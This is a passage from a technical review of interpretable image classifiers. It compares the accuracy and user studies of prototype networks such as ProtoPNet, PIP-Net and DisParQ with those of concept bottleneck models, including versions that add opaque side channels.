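Here m′ is the number of prototypes per class, and δ, between 0 and 1, limits how far the prototypes may move. The product inside the logarithm lies between 2 and 2.25, so with ten prototypes per class the leading species has to be at least 13.9 points ahead. That is a large lead, given that a good match in the paper's examples scores between 4 and 6.5. The theorem also assumes weights of 0 between a prototype and other species, whereas the first stage uses −0.5. The theorem explains why projection need not do harm, but the accuracy that Chen and colleagues measured afterwards is better evidence that it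 didn't.

In the third stage, training adjusts only the final layer, with a penalty that pushes the weights connecting each prototype to species other than its own towards zero. This reduces reasoning such as "it is a sparrow because it does not look like a gull". *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 45 papers on such networks, describes ProtoPNet's final weights as constrained to be positive, but the original training penalises negative weights without forbidding them.

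ProtoPNet displays a prototype by enlarging its 7 × 7 similarity map to the size of the photograph and drawing a rectangle around the highest 5 per cent of values. Later work found errors in these maps and proposed fixes.

On CUB photographs cropped to the bird, ProtoPNet was 1.5 and 2.9 percentage points more accurate than the plain network with the two VGG encoders, but 0.3 to 3.5 points less accurate with the ResNets and DenseNets. The best single ProtoPNet reached 80.2 per cent, compared with 80.5 for the same DenseNet without prototypes. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8 per cent, but a reader then has 30 prototypes per species to look through. Accuracy was lower on uncropped photographs, where three single networks reached 72.7 to 75.7 per cent and their combination reached 80.8.

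### ProtoTree, ProtoPool and PIP-Net

Giving every species its own ten prototypes produces many near-duplicates, because several species may share a feature such as a wing bar. Much of the later work therefore tries to shorten the explanation.

ProtoTree replaces the weighted sum with a decision tree. Each node holds one prototype, and the network takes one branch if the photograph contains a close enough match and the other if it does not. The path ends at a leaf that names the species. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) describes the version for CUB, which has 511 decision nodes but needs at most ten decisions per photograph.

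ProtoPool lets species share a pool of prototypes. Each species has a few slots, and each slot starts as a probability distribution over the pool. Training gradually sharpens the distribution until it selects one prototype. ProtoPool also subtracts a prototype's average similarity across the grid from its highest similarity, so a prototype that matches everywhere, such as one of plain sky, scores low.

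PIP-Net uses each of the encoder's output channels as a prototype instead of learning separate prototype vectors. It normalises activations across the channels so that each patch is assigned mostly to one prototype. The network is trained to assign two altered copies of the same patch, for instance with different colours, to the same prototype. The final layer's weights cannot be negative. Without stored vectors, PIP-Net needs no projection step, and users learn what a prototype means from the patches that activate it most.

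In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) trained ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net under the same conditions, with a ResNet-50 encoder and a 7 × 7 grid. They counted a prototype as active on a photograph if its score was at least a tenth of the highest score for that photograph.

| Model | Accuracy, CUB (%) | Accuracy, Stanford Cars (%) | Prototypes, CUB | Active per bird photograph |
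|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2 | 82.6 | 2,000 | 1,348 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3 | 83.3 | 205 | 168 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0 | 85.8 | 858 | 68 |

These accuracies are 5 to 10 per cent below those originally reported. Schlinge and colleagues attribute the shortfall mainly to shorter prototype vectors and, for PIP-Net, to a coarser grid than its designers used. The table is a fair comparison of the three designs but a poor guide to what they can achieve, and it includes no opaque network.

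The counts of active prototypes are more worrying than the accuracies. A user of ProtoPNet typically sees only the few best matches, while more than a thousand other prototypes also respond to the photograph. Many of these have weights near zero for the predicted species, but some of the rest do affect the prediction. When Schlinge and colleagues removed the prototypes that seemed to respond to the background, as Chen and colleagues recommend, accuracy on CUB fell from 70.2 to 69.1 per cent, so some of them had apparently been contributing to correct predictions. The final layer also had about one negative weight for every four positive ones.

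In all three models, prototypes rarely corresponded to a single body part. A person looking at one photograph could often guess what a prototype stood for, but the guess tended to fail when Schlinge and colleagues compared the matched patch with the prototype's nearest training patch. PIP-Net did best on most measures, and its scores changed least when the researchers altered the images' brightness and colour and added noise, blur and compression.

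### DisParQ and vision foundation models

ProtoPNet trains its encoder to tell species apart. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, October 2026) instead finds parts in a vision foundation model, a large encoder that has already learned from a huge collection of pictures and serves many tasks. It does this without changing the model or using class labels. The main experiments use DINOv2, which learned from pictures without captions.

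DisParQ refines DINOv2's patch vectors into a 32 × 32 grid and compares each location with 1,024 prototypes by squared distance. It keeps the 16 prototypes that best match the image and assigns each location to one of them, which divides the image into regions such as head, wing and background. For each region, it then computes how the average vector differs from the prototype and rounds this difference to a code of 16 numbers, each with 64 possible values. The code distinguishes between variants of the same part, such as different kinds of beak.

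A second network, the decoder, receives only the prototypes, their locations and the codes. During training it has to rebuild the summary vector that DINOv2 computed for the whole photograph. If it succeeds, the description has kept most of what DINOv2 extracted. Pardyl and colleagues then fit an ordinary linear classifier to the rebuilt vector. They also built PIP-Net on the same unchanged DINOv2, with class labels, and measured the accuracy of a linear classifier on its prototype scores:

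| Data set | DINOv2 alone (%) | DisParQ (%) | PIP-Net on DINOv2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 90.4 | 89.4 | 88.9 |
| Stanford Cars | 93.2 | 91.0 | 91.4 |
| Stanford Dogs | 88.6 | 87.8 | 87.1 |
| Oxford Flowers | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.6 |

On ImageNet, DisParQ reached 83.2 per cent accuracy and DINOv2 alone reached 83.4. Prototype networks now score about 2 percentage points or less below comparable opaque networks on these data sets, whereas the original ProtoPNet scored up to 3.5 points below. Most of the rise in accuracy since then comes from better encoders, which have improved the opaque networks by about as much.

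DisParQ's final step is harder to interpret than ProtoPNet's. In ProtoPNet, each prototype adds a visible number of points to each species' score. DisParQ passes the description through an opaque decoder, which gives no such points. Pardyl and colleagues explain a prediction by deleting one region's prototype from the description, decoding the rest again and measuring how far the class score falls. This explanation is post hoc, but it operates on at most 16 parts instead of thousands of pixels. In 25 examples, the four most important parts accounted for 56 to 100 per cent of the sum of these falls.

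The codes also contain a lot of information that nobody has named. A single region's code has 64¹⁶ possible values, roughly 10²⁹, and removing the codes lowered a linear classifier's accuracy by 12.2 points. Pardyl and colleagues found that the codes for one part group by species: the four beaks with codes closest to that of an evening grosbeak's beak all belonged to evening grosbeaks. This information improves accuracy, but a reader who sees only the name and location of each part misses much of what the classifier uses to identify the species.

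Retraining the encoder can raise accuracy but make prototypes keep less closely to single parts. When Pardyl and colleagues retrained the DINOv2 encoder along with the rest of PIP-Net, accuracy rose from 88.8 to 90.0 per cent on CUB and from 91.5 to 93.2 per cent on Stanford Cars, level with the opaque model. But on PartImageNet, a set of photographs with outlined parts, a measure of how closely each prototype keeps to one part fell from 37.1 to 22.1 per cent, although accuracy did not fall.

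### Closeness in the encoder and similarity to the eye

The main objection to all these networks is that the parts they match may not look alike to a person. ProtoPNet's explanation is exact about distances in the encoder's space, but nothing in its training makes those distances agree with human vision. The loss rewards any feature that brings photographs of one species together and keeps other species away. A patch with a red head might match a prototype because of the colour, the outline or the texture of the feathers, and the single similarity score does not show which. Users have to work out the shared property for themselves, as Elhadri and colleagues point out, and may well settle on the one they expected.

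Projection guarantees that the prototype has a real picture, but the encoder may respond to different features of that picture than the user notices. If the encoder reacts mostly to redness, it could place a red berry very close to a cardinal's head. The explanation would then report the similarity calculation accurately but mislead the user about why the two matched.

Hoffmann and colleagues, cited by Kim and colleagues, found that ProtoPNet's measure of similarity does not correspond to similarity of meaning and that an attacker can exploit the mismatch. According to Schlinge and colleagues, the same study found that ProtoPNet had trouble with compression artefacts, which people barely notice. Elhadri and colleagues report that training the same design twice can produce quite different prototypes, and therefore inconsistent explanations. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes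 for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) responds by adding a further explanation of each prototype.

Better encoders have narrowed the gap but not closed it. On the CUB dataset, Pardyl and colleagues measured purity, the share of a prototype's matched patches that overlap the same annotated body part. DisParQ scored 54.5 per cent, while PIP-Net, trained with labels on the same encoder, scored 47.0 per cent.

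### Studies with people

HIVE (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations) was the first study to test ProtoPNet and ProtoTree on people. Kim and colleagues ran 19 experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk with 50 participants each. They used bird photographs and hid the species names so participants had to rely on the explanations.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With ProtoPNet, they accepted 73.2 per cent of the correct predictions and 53.6 per cent of the wrong ones. With ProtoTree, they accepted 66.0 per cent of the correct predictions and 62.8 per cent of the wrong ones. With Grad-CAM's heat maps, they accepted 67.2 per cent of the wrong predictions. Participants who saw any of these explanations thus believed the network more often than not even when it was wrong.

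In the other task, participants saw explanations for four candidate species and had to pick the correct one, so guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. On photographs that the networks had classified correctly, participants picked the right species in 54.5 per cent of cases with ProtoPNet, 33.8 per cent with ProtoTree and 71.2 per cent with Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method, on an ordinary network. On photographs that the ordinary network had misclassified, accuracy with Grad-CAM fell to 26.4 per cent. Kim and colleagues did not run that test for the prototype networks. After pilot studies, they had also simplified the prototype explanations. They left out ProtoPNet's scores and weights. With ProtoTree, they showed participants the network's path through the tree and left them only the last two decisions.

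Participants also rated how similar each matched pair of patches looked. For ProtoTree, these ratings had almost no correlation (0.06) with the network's similarity scores. For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues found no significant relationship in either task (p = 0.49 and 0.12). These p-values are consistent with a sample of only about ten data points, so a moderate relationship could have gone undetected, and the ProtoTree result is stronger evidence for the gap between human and network judgments of similarity.

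Participants still wanted explanations. On average, they said a model without explanations would have to be 6.2 per cent more accurate before they preferred it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 per cent more accurate for high-risk ones. Today's prototype networks lose much less accuracy than that, although it is odd that participants would give up so much accuracy for explanations that had just persuaded them to accept wrong answers.

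Pardyl and colleagues ran a newer study with 120 participants from the platform Clickworker. Each participant answered 42 questions about prototypes from DisParQ, PIP-Net and CFM, a concept model that takes its vocabulary from language. In half of the questions, participants saw several patches that activate one prototype and rated from 1 to 5 how consistently the patches showed the same visual feature. Overall, they rated DisParQ significantly higher than both other models. The difference was largest on birds, while all three models received similarly low ratings on the more varied pictures of PartImageNet.

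The other questions tested part retrieval. Participants saw a prototype's patches and a new photograph with four marked regions, and chose the region they thought the model would match to the prototype. They were right 69 per cent of the time for DisParQ, 60 per cent for PIP-Net and about 52 per cent for CFM, compared with at most 25 per cent for guessing. On birds, DisParQ's 65.0 per cent was not significantly better than PIP-Net's 63.6. This tests the gap more directly than HIVE's main tasks, because people can only choose correctly, other than by luck, if they see roughly the same resemblance as the model. With current prototypes, they evidently often do. The study did not test whether they could also catch the model's mistakes, which HIVE's participants did badly.

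The strongest result for practical use comes from medicine. Intensive-care units monitor patients' brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG) to detect seizures and other harmful patterns, which are hard to tell apart. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) presents a prototype network that sorts 50-second recordings into six classes. The network compares whole recordings, rather than parts of them, with 45 stored ones, 15 of which represent cases between two classes. The journal version of the study appeared in *NEJM AI* in May 2024.

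Eight medical workers, including a nurse, an EEG technician and several doctors, classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart. None was an EEG specialist. Three had the network's help in the first round and the other five in the second. Average accuracy was 47 per cent without help and 71 per cent with it, and all eight improved significantly. They took 32 seconds per recording with help and 25 without.

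It is unknown how much the prototypes contributed. When participants had the network's help, they saw both a comparable stored recording and a bar chart of the predicted classes, and no group saw the bar chart alone. Participants might have achieved much of the gain by choosing the class with the tallest bar. One participant said the system struggled most with finding comparable recordings. Barnett and colleagues had also chosen recordings on which experts largely agreed, so the benefit could be smaller on ambiguous cases.

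The prototype network performed slightly better than SPaRCNet, the opaque network that supplied its encoder, with an average AUC of 0.91 against 0.89. When Barnett and colleagues resampled whole patients, the more appropriate check because one patient contributes many recordings, the prototype network had the higher average AUC in only 77 per cent of the samples. They nevertheless call the difference statistically significant under every resampling method they used. The prototype network's longer input may also have helped, since SPaRCNet was designed for 10-second recordings.

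Barnett and colleagues describe the network's explanations as having perfect fidelity. That is true of how the network uses similarity scores to reach a classification, but they acknowledge that a clinician still has to infer how much qualities such as wave amplitude or the distance between peaks contributed to a match.

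## Concept bottleneck models: predicting named concepts first

A prototype network shows which patches match, but the user has to work out which property they share. In a concept bottleneck model, the properties have names from the start. The encoder scores a fixed list of concepts, such as "striped chest" and "white throat", and a simple layer predicts the answer from those scores alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its name, but researchers were already recognising faces and animals from lists of attributes around 2009. Ordinary deep networks then overtook those systems in accuracy. Interest has since returned, and *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 papers, over 80 per cent of which deal only with images.

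### The design

The model is a series hybrid, with an opaque encoder g and a readable final layer f:

$$c = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(c)$$

Here c is a list of k numbers, one per concept. Koh and colleagues build such a model from an ordinary network by resizing one layer to k units and training each unit to match the human label for its concept. People have to label the concepts in the training data, but the finished model computes c without those labels.

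The final layer f receives only the concept scores c, so changing a score feeds into the answer, unlike in some other networks that predict concepts as a second task alongside the answer. The drawback is that the scores have to carry everything in the photograph that bears on the answer. Knab and colleagues point out that if the list of concepts is incomplete, either accuracy suffers or the missing information leaks into scores whose names don't describe it. A longer list or a more complex f can recover the accuracy, but gives the user more to read.

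### Independent, sequential and joint training

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. In independent training, g learns to predict the human concept labels from the photographs, and f learns to predict the species from the human labels themselves. The parts meet only when the model is in use. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, including the wrong ones. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

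$$L_Y\bigl(f(g(x)),\,y\bigr) + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{k} L_{C_j}\bigl(g_j(x),\,c_j\bigr)$$

Here L_Y is the error on the answer, L_C is the error on each concept, and λ sets how much weight the concept error gets. Joint training approaches sequential training as λ grows large, while as λ approaches zero the model becomes an ordinary network whose middle layer need not match the named concepts.

Suppose g often misses the stripes on birds in shade. An independently trained f still relies heavily on the stripe score, because it learned from correct labels. A sequentially trained f can learn to give that score less weight. Joint training can also change g, so that the "striped chest" score also responds to something else that helps identify the species. This can raise accuracy, but it misleads anyone who takes the concept's name literally.

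### The first experiments: knees and birds

The first data set contained 36,369 data points from knee X-rays. The task was to grade the severity of osteoarthritis on a four-step scale. The ten concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, came from radiologists' assessments. The second data set was CUB, with 112 of its bird attributes as concepts. In the results below, lower numbers are better, and the X-ray column gives the root-mean-square error in grades.

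| Training | X-ray grade error | Wrong species (%) | Wrong bird concepts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0 | 3.4 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3 | 3.4 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9 | 3.1 |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5 | 9.3 |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. Knees are a favourable case because radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade. The X-ray models were also harder to interpret than the basic design, because f was a small three-layer network instead of a weighted sum.

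On the birds, f was a single linear layer, and the bottleneck reduced accuracy. Koh and colleagues call their models competitive, which is fair for joint training, but the other two versions made over a third more mistakes than the ordinary network. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because a linear classifier on DINOv2 gets about 90 per cent of CUB photographs right.

The last column also compares the design with a post-hoc alternative. Koh and colleagues trained linear probes, small classifiers that predict the concepts from an ordinary network's internal values. The probes made nearly three times as many concept errors as the bottleneck models. Even with an accurate probe, it would be unclear how to change the network's internal values so that only one concept changes.

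However, an encoder can achieve low error on the bird concepts by recognising the species first. CUB's attribute labels are noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If most photographs of crows had the label "black wings", every crow received it, including crows whose wings were hidden.

In another experiment, they pasted the birds of each species onto one type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7 per cent of the birds, compared with 48 to 50 per cent for the bottleneck models. The bottleneck reduced the reliance on backgrounds but clearly did not remove it. Species with different backgrounds share concepts such as black wings, so the background is less useful for predicting a concept than for predicting a species.

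### Correcting a missed concept

An intervention replaces one of the model's concept scores with the user's own value and recomputes the answer. Suppose a model distinguishes Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows by three concepts. As in the models that Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, built for their experiments, each score runs from −1 (absent) to +1 (present), and a positive total means Savannah sparrow. The photograph shows a Savannah sparrow, but the encoder misses its striped chest. With invented weights, the calculation is:

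| Concept | Weight | Encoder's score | Contribution | Score after correction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | 2.0 | −0.6 | −1.2 | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| White throat | 1.0 | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Warm-coloured chest | −1.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| Total | | | −0.7 | | +2.5 |
| Prediction | | | Le Conte's | | Savannah |

The probability of a Savannah sparrow rises from 33 to 92 per cent. The user can see the stripes and needs no knowledge of sparrows to make the correction. The two calculations also show exactly why the model was wrong. With the other scores unchanged, it would have chosen the right species if it had detected the stripes. This explanation describes the model rather than birds. In an example from Koh and colleagues, a swollen knee may help a model predict arthritis although swelling does not cause it.

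Correcting one score does not change the others. If poor light also distorted the score for the chest's colour, the user has to notice and correct that score separately.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the data set's labels. On the X-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the error from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3. The effect of corrections depended on how the model was trained. Independent training gave slightly worse predictions before any correction but the best ones once all ten concepts were correct, because its f had learned from correct labels. In a joint model with a very small λ, corrections made the predictions slightly worse, since the scores no longer closely matched the concepts they were named after. Corrections also helped less when f was linear than when it was a three-layer network. Koh and colleagues could not explain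 this difference, which is a drawback of the design because the linear version is easier to interpret.

For the bird photographs, they corrected related concepts together, so that one answer about wing colour set all the wing-colour scores. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups. The simulated user never made a mistake and took the "true" values from labels that are the same for every photograph of a species, so correcting many groups comes close to telling the model the species.

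### Obtaining concepts without human labels

Few data sets come with concept labels, and collecting them is expensive. Knab and colleagues distinguish two ways to address this. Some methods name the concepts first and then train the model to detect them, while others find recurring patterns and name them afterwards.

Both approaches usually depend on CLIP, an image encoder and a text encoder trained together on captioned images. CLIP gives an image and a fitting description similar vectors, so the similarity between an image's vector and the vector for "striped chest" can serve as a rough score for that concept.

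In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) ask the language model GPT-3 for the most important features of each class, the things commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. They then remove long phrases, near-duplicates, concepts that CLIP barely detects in the training images and concepts too close to a class name, since "lemon" would not explain a prediction of "lemon". CLIP scores every training image for each remaining concept, and these scores replace human labels. The method then trains one unit per concept on top of an existing network so that each unit's values follow CLIP's scores across the images, and drops the units that follow them poorly. Finally, it trains a linear layer with only about 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class, to keep the explanations short.

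This made the design practical for ImageNet, where the model used 4,505 concepts and reached 72.0 per cent accuracy, against 76.1 for the network it was built on. Part of this loss comes from the sparse final layer that keeps explanations short, since the original network reached 74.4 per cent with an equally sparse final layer and no concepts. On CUB, the label-free model used 211 concepts from GPT-3 and none of the data set's own attributes, and reached 74.3 per cent, against 76.7 for the original network. Later models can use newer sources of concepts, such as DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) also tests.

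A language model proposes these concepts without looking at the images, and some may be impossible for the encoder to detect. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, therefore reversed the order. Their model, DN-CBM, uses a sparse autoencoder to find concepts that CLIP already represents. The autoencoder turns CLIP's vector a for an image into a much longer list of non-negative activations u, and then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of learned dictionary vectors p:

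$$\hat{a} = \sum_j u_j\,p_j, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{a} - a \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_j u_j$$

The first term of the loss rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises activations, so the autoencoder learns to describe each image with few of them. Each dictionary vector lies in the same space as CLIP's text vectors, so DN-CBM names it by comparing it with the vectors of 20,000 common English words and taking the closest word. DN-CBM uses the same named concepts for every data set, and only the final linear layer needs training for each one.

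How well the names fit depends on the vocabulary. Two concepts were both named "bridges", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. Adding those terms to the vocabulary gave them different names. When Rao and colleagues instead removed the word "bridge", the closest remaining names included "prague" and "lisbon". Some concepts had no close match in the vocabulary, and people often saw no consistent theme in the images that activated these concepts most strongly. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) instead names each concept by using a multimodal language model to summarise what its most strongly activating images have in common.

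DN-CBM scores the image as a whole, so its concepts have no location. In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) instead apply a sparse autoencoder to each patch, so a user can see where in the photograph a concept is active. There are 8,192 concepts, of which about 12 are active per patch. The method also identifies pairs in which one concept, such as "turtle", is nearly always active wherever another, such as "leatherback turtle", is active. It treats the first as the parent of the second and uses these pairs to find more specific names. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, five people rated each of about 1,000 concepts. More than half of the concepts were rated mostly or completely consistent, but a large minority had weaker ratings. In Pardyl and colleagues' study, people also found CFM's concepts harder to locate in new photographs than those of the other models.

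The accuracies below all use the same version of CLIP. LaBo is another model that takes its concepts from a language model.

| Final linear layer trained on | ImageNet (%) | Places365 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Label-free concepts (GPT-3) | 75.4 | 50.6 |
| LaBo's concepts | 78.9 | – |
| DN-CBM's concepts | 79.5 | 55.1 |
| CFM's concepts | 78.9 | 55.4 |
| CLIP's own unnamed values | 80.2 | 55.1 |

The best concept models come within about 1 percentage point of the opaque encoder on ImageNet and match it on Places365, a scene dataset. This is less surprising for DN-CBM and CFM, because an autoencoder that reconstructs CLIP's vector well has to keep most of its information. A linear layer should therefore do nearly as well on the autoencoder's activations as on the vector itself, whether or not the activations are named correctly.

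Rao and colleagues also tested whether the concept names were good enough to use in repairing a model. They trained a DN-CBM to distinguish landbirds from waterbirds on photographs in which every landbird stood on land and every waterbird on water. The model used only five concepts per class. Removing the concepts unrelated to birds raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 57.5 to 71.3 per cent and on landbirds on water from 71.3 to 86.6 per cent. Accuracy on the combinations seen in training fell by less than 2 points. The edit needed no retraining and, unlike correcting the concepts for a single photograph, applies to all later predictions.

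### Two user studies from 2026

Koh and colleagues expected that a radiologist who corrected the model might outperform either one alone, but noted that only studies with people could show this. Bogani and colleagues ran two such studies. In the first, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, a familiar task with vague concepts such as "time pressure" and "operational tone". In the second, 342 people decided whether a photograph showed a Le Conte's or a Savannah sparrow, an unfamiliar task with visible concepts such as "striped chest".

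Each participant judged ten items under one of four conditions: no help, the model's predicted label, the label with six concepts marked as detected or not, or the same display with concepts that the participant could switch on and off. In the last condition, the label updated after each change. The model was right on eight of the ten items.

| Support | Correct, emails (%) | Correct, birds (%) |
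|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Label only | 81 | 79 |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Label and editable concepts | 83 | 83 |

For emails, all three kinds of help improved accuracy significantly, and they did not differ significantly from one another. For birds, only the two conditions with concepts improved accuracy significantly, and neither was significantly better than the label alone. These averages are only weak evidence that concepts add anything to the label. Fixed concepts did help on emails that the model got wrong, where participants who saw them were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for those who saw only the label.

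Participants who could edit the concepts mostly used the feature as intended. For emails, they changed 22 per cent of the wrongly detected concepts and 9 per cent of the correctly detected ones. For birds, the figures were 33 and 5 per cent. Most of the model's concept errors went uncorrected. About a third of the participants (31 of 87 for emails and 30 of 86 for birds) never changed a concept.

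Interacting with the concepts was associated with higher accuracy only for birds. Participants classified 88 per cent of the birds correctly when they had changed at least one concept and 79 per cent when they had not. For emails, the figures were 82 and 83 per cent. Bogani and colleagues conclude that interactive concepts help when the task is hard for the user, the concepts are easy to identify and the user engages with them.

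The difference may also arise because correcting concepts could improve the bird model much more than the email model. The full bird model classified 81.4 per cent of the 59 test photographs correctly, but its final layer classified all of them correctly when given perfectly correct concepts, so corrections could in principle repair every mistake. This was possible because Bogani and colleagues picked attributes whose labels differ between the two species. The email model reached 92.3 per cent with its own concept scores and only about 93 per cent with correct ones, so even a user who corrected every concept would have barely improved its accuracy. A designer can run the same check before letting users correct concepts, to see how much corrections could help.

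The strongest result in favour of interaction comes from excluding participants who never interacted. The remaining bird participants reached 86 per cent accuracy, significantly above the 79 per cent with the label alone (p = 0.049). But these participants selected themselves and may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that the same exclusion brought no comparable improvement for emails. Their supplementary tables weaken this reply. After the exclusion, the odds ratio for a correct answer, relative to participants without help, rose from 1.98 to 2.69 for birds and from 1.65 to 2.04 for emails. Some of the benefit is therefore probably due to self-selection. To measure the rest, an experiment would have to require a random group of participants to interact.

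Average trust in the model did not differ significantly between the three groups with help in either study, so seeing the concepts did not measurably raise it. However, participants who had edited concepts agreed less strongly than the label-only group that the system could beat a human novice. Their median ratings on a seven-point scale were 3.5 against 4 for emails and 4 against 5 for birds. They had looked more closely at the model's errors, but they were too sceptical on this question, because the model's 80 per cent accuracy was higher than that of unaided participants in both tasks.

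In an exploratory analysis of the bird study, participants who could not edit the concepts tended to reject the model's correct predictions more often as the number of wrong concepts rose. This tendency disappeared among participants who could edit them. The effect was small, and only the difference between the two groups was significant (p = 0.042), but it suggests that letting users correct wrong concepts can make them less likely to reject correct predictions, even when the corrections don't change the label.

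## Concept models with an opaque channel beside the concepts

The accuracy of a concept bottleneck model is limited by its list of concepts. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) measured this limit by shortening the lists of two data sets. They kept 22 of the 112 concepts commonly used for CUB, and 9 of the 85 in AwA2, a collection of 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal. They then trained a linear layer on the true concept labels, so that encoder errors could not affect the result. With the full lists, this layer identified every bird in CUB and every animal in AwA2. With the shortened lists, it identified 84.9 per cent of the birds and 76.2 per cent of the animals. An ordinary network without concepts reached 92.5 per cent on AwA2.

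Concept lists are often incomplete outside such experiments too. A set of concepts for skin lesions, for instance, may lack some of the signs that matter for a diagnosis. Many designers therefore add an opaque path, or side channel, to make a side-by-side hybrid. The side channel can recover most of the lost accuracy, but the concepts then explain only part of each prediction.

### A correction added to the concept total

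Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a concept model on top of a finished network. For each concept, they trained a simple classifier to separate the encoder's vectors for images with and without the concept, which gives a direction v in the encoder's space. The concept's score measures how far a new image's vector e(x) extends in that direction, and a sparse linear layer predicts the class from the scores. The hybrid version, PCBM-h, adds a second linear function that reads the encoder's vector directly:

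$$\hat{y} = \underbrace{\sum_i w_i c_i + b}_{\text{concepts}} + \underbrace{r\cdot e(x) + b_r}_{\text{opaque correction}}, \qquad c_i = \frac{e(x)\cdot v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert^2}$$

Training fits the concept layer first, freezes it and then fits the correction r to the remaining errors. The figures below are percentages of correct answers, except those for the two skin-lesion sets, which are AUCs.

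| Data set | Original network | Concepts only | PCBM-h |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.8 | 77.7 | 87.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.1 | 52.0 | 68.0 |
| CUB | 61.2 | 58.8 | 61.0 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the concepts-only model comparable to the original on every data set except CIFAR-100, but this is generous because the model loses 11 points on CIFAR-10. PCBM-h recovers most of the loss, as expected from the formula. Each concept score is a linear function of e(x), so the two parts together are equivalent to one linear layer on the encoder's vector, much like the final layer of an ordinary network. Quite different concept weights could produce identical predictions if r changed to compensate, so only the order of training ties the concept weights to the task.

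### When the concept list gives the wrong reason

Suppose a PCBM-h distinguishes Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows with the same invented concept weights as in the earlier example. A positive total again means Savannah sparrow.

| Part of the model | Weight | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | 2.0 | +0.7 | +1.4 |
| White throat | 1.0 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Warm-coloured chest | −1.5 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
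| All concepts | | | +1.2 |
| Opaque path | | | −2.0 |
| Total | | | −0.8 |

The concepts alone would give the Savannah sparrow a probability of 77 per cent. The opaque path lowers this to 31 per cent, so the model predicts Le Conte's. A user who sees only this label and the list of concepts, which doesn't show the opaque path's effect, will probably attribute the prediction to the warm-coloured chest, a concept that favours Le Conte's. But without that concept the total would still be −0.2 and the prediction would be the same.

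Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that the correction changes predictions mostly where the concept layer was wrong. This helps accuracy, but when the correction changes a prediction, the concepts support a different class from the model's final prediction. They also warn that the correction may dominate when the concepts are insufficient.

### Unlabelled concepts and concept embeddings

Yoshihide Sawada and Keigo Nakamura proposed in 2022 to extend the list with concepts that nobody has labelled. As Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, explain, the aim was to reduce leakage into the named scores by giving the extra information a place of its own. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe the output as a weighted sum of both kinds of concept:

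$$\hat{y} = \sum_i \theta_i(x)\,c_i(x) + \sum_j \theta'_j(x)\,u_j(x)$$

Here c denotes the named concepts and u the unlabelled ones. As in SENN, a network computes new weights for every input, and Debot and Marra count these weights as part of the side channel. The side channel can therefore affect the prediction even when every unlabelled concept is zero. For example, if "striped chest" has a weight of +2 in one photograph and −2 in the next, the same concept score favours a different species in each.

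The concept embedding model, or CEM, which Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2022, mixes the two kinds of information more thoroughly. For each concept, the encoder produces one vector for "present" and one for "absent", and the score c between 0 and 1 sets the proportions in which the model mixes them:

$$z_i = c_i\,z_i^{+}(x) + (1-c_i)\,z_i^{-}(x)$$

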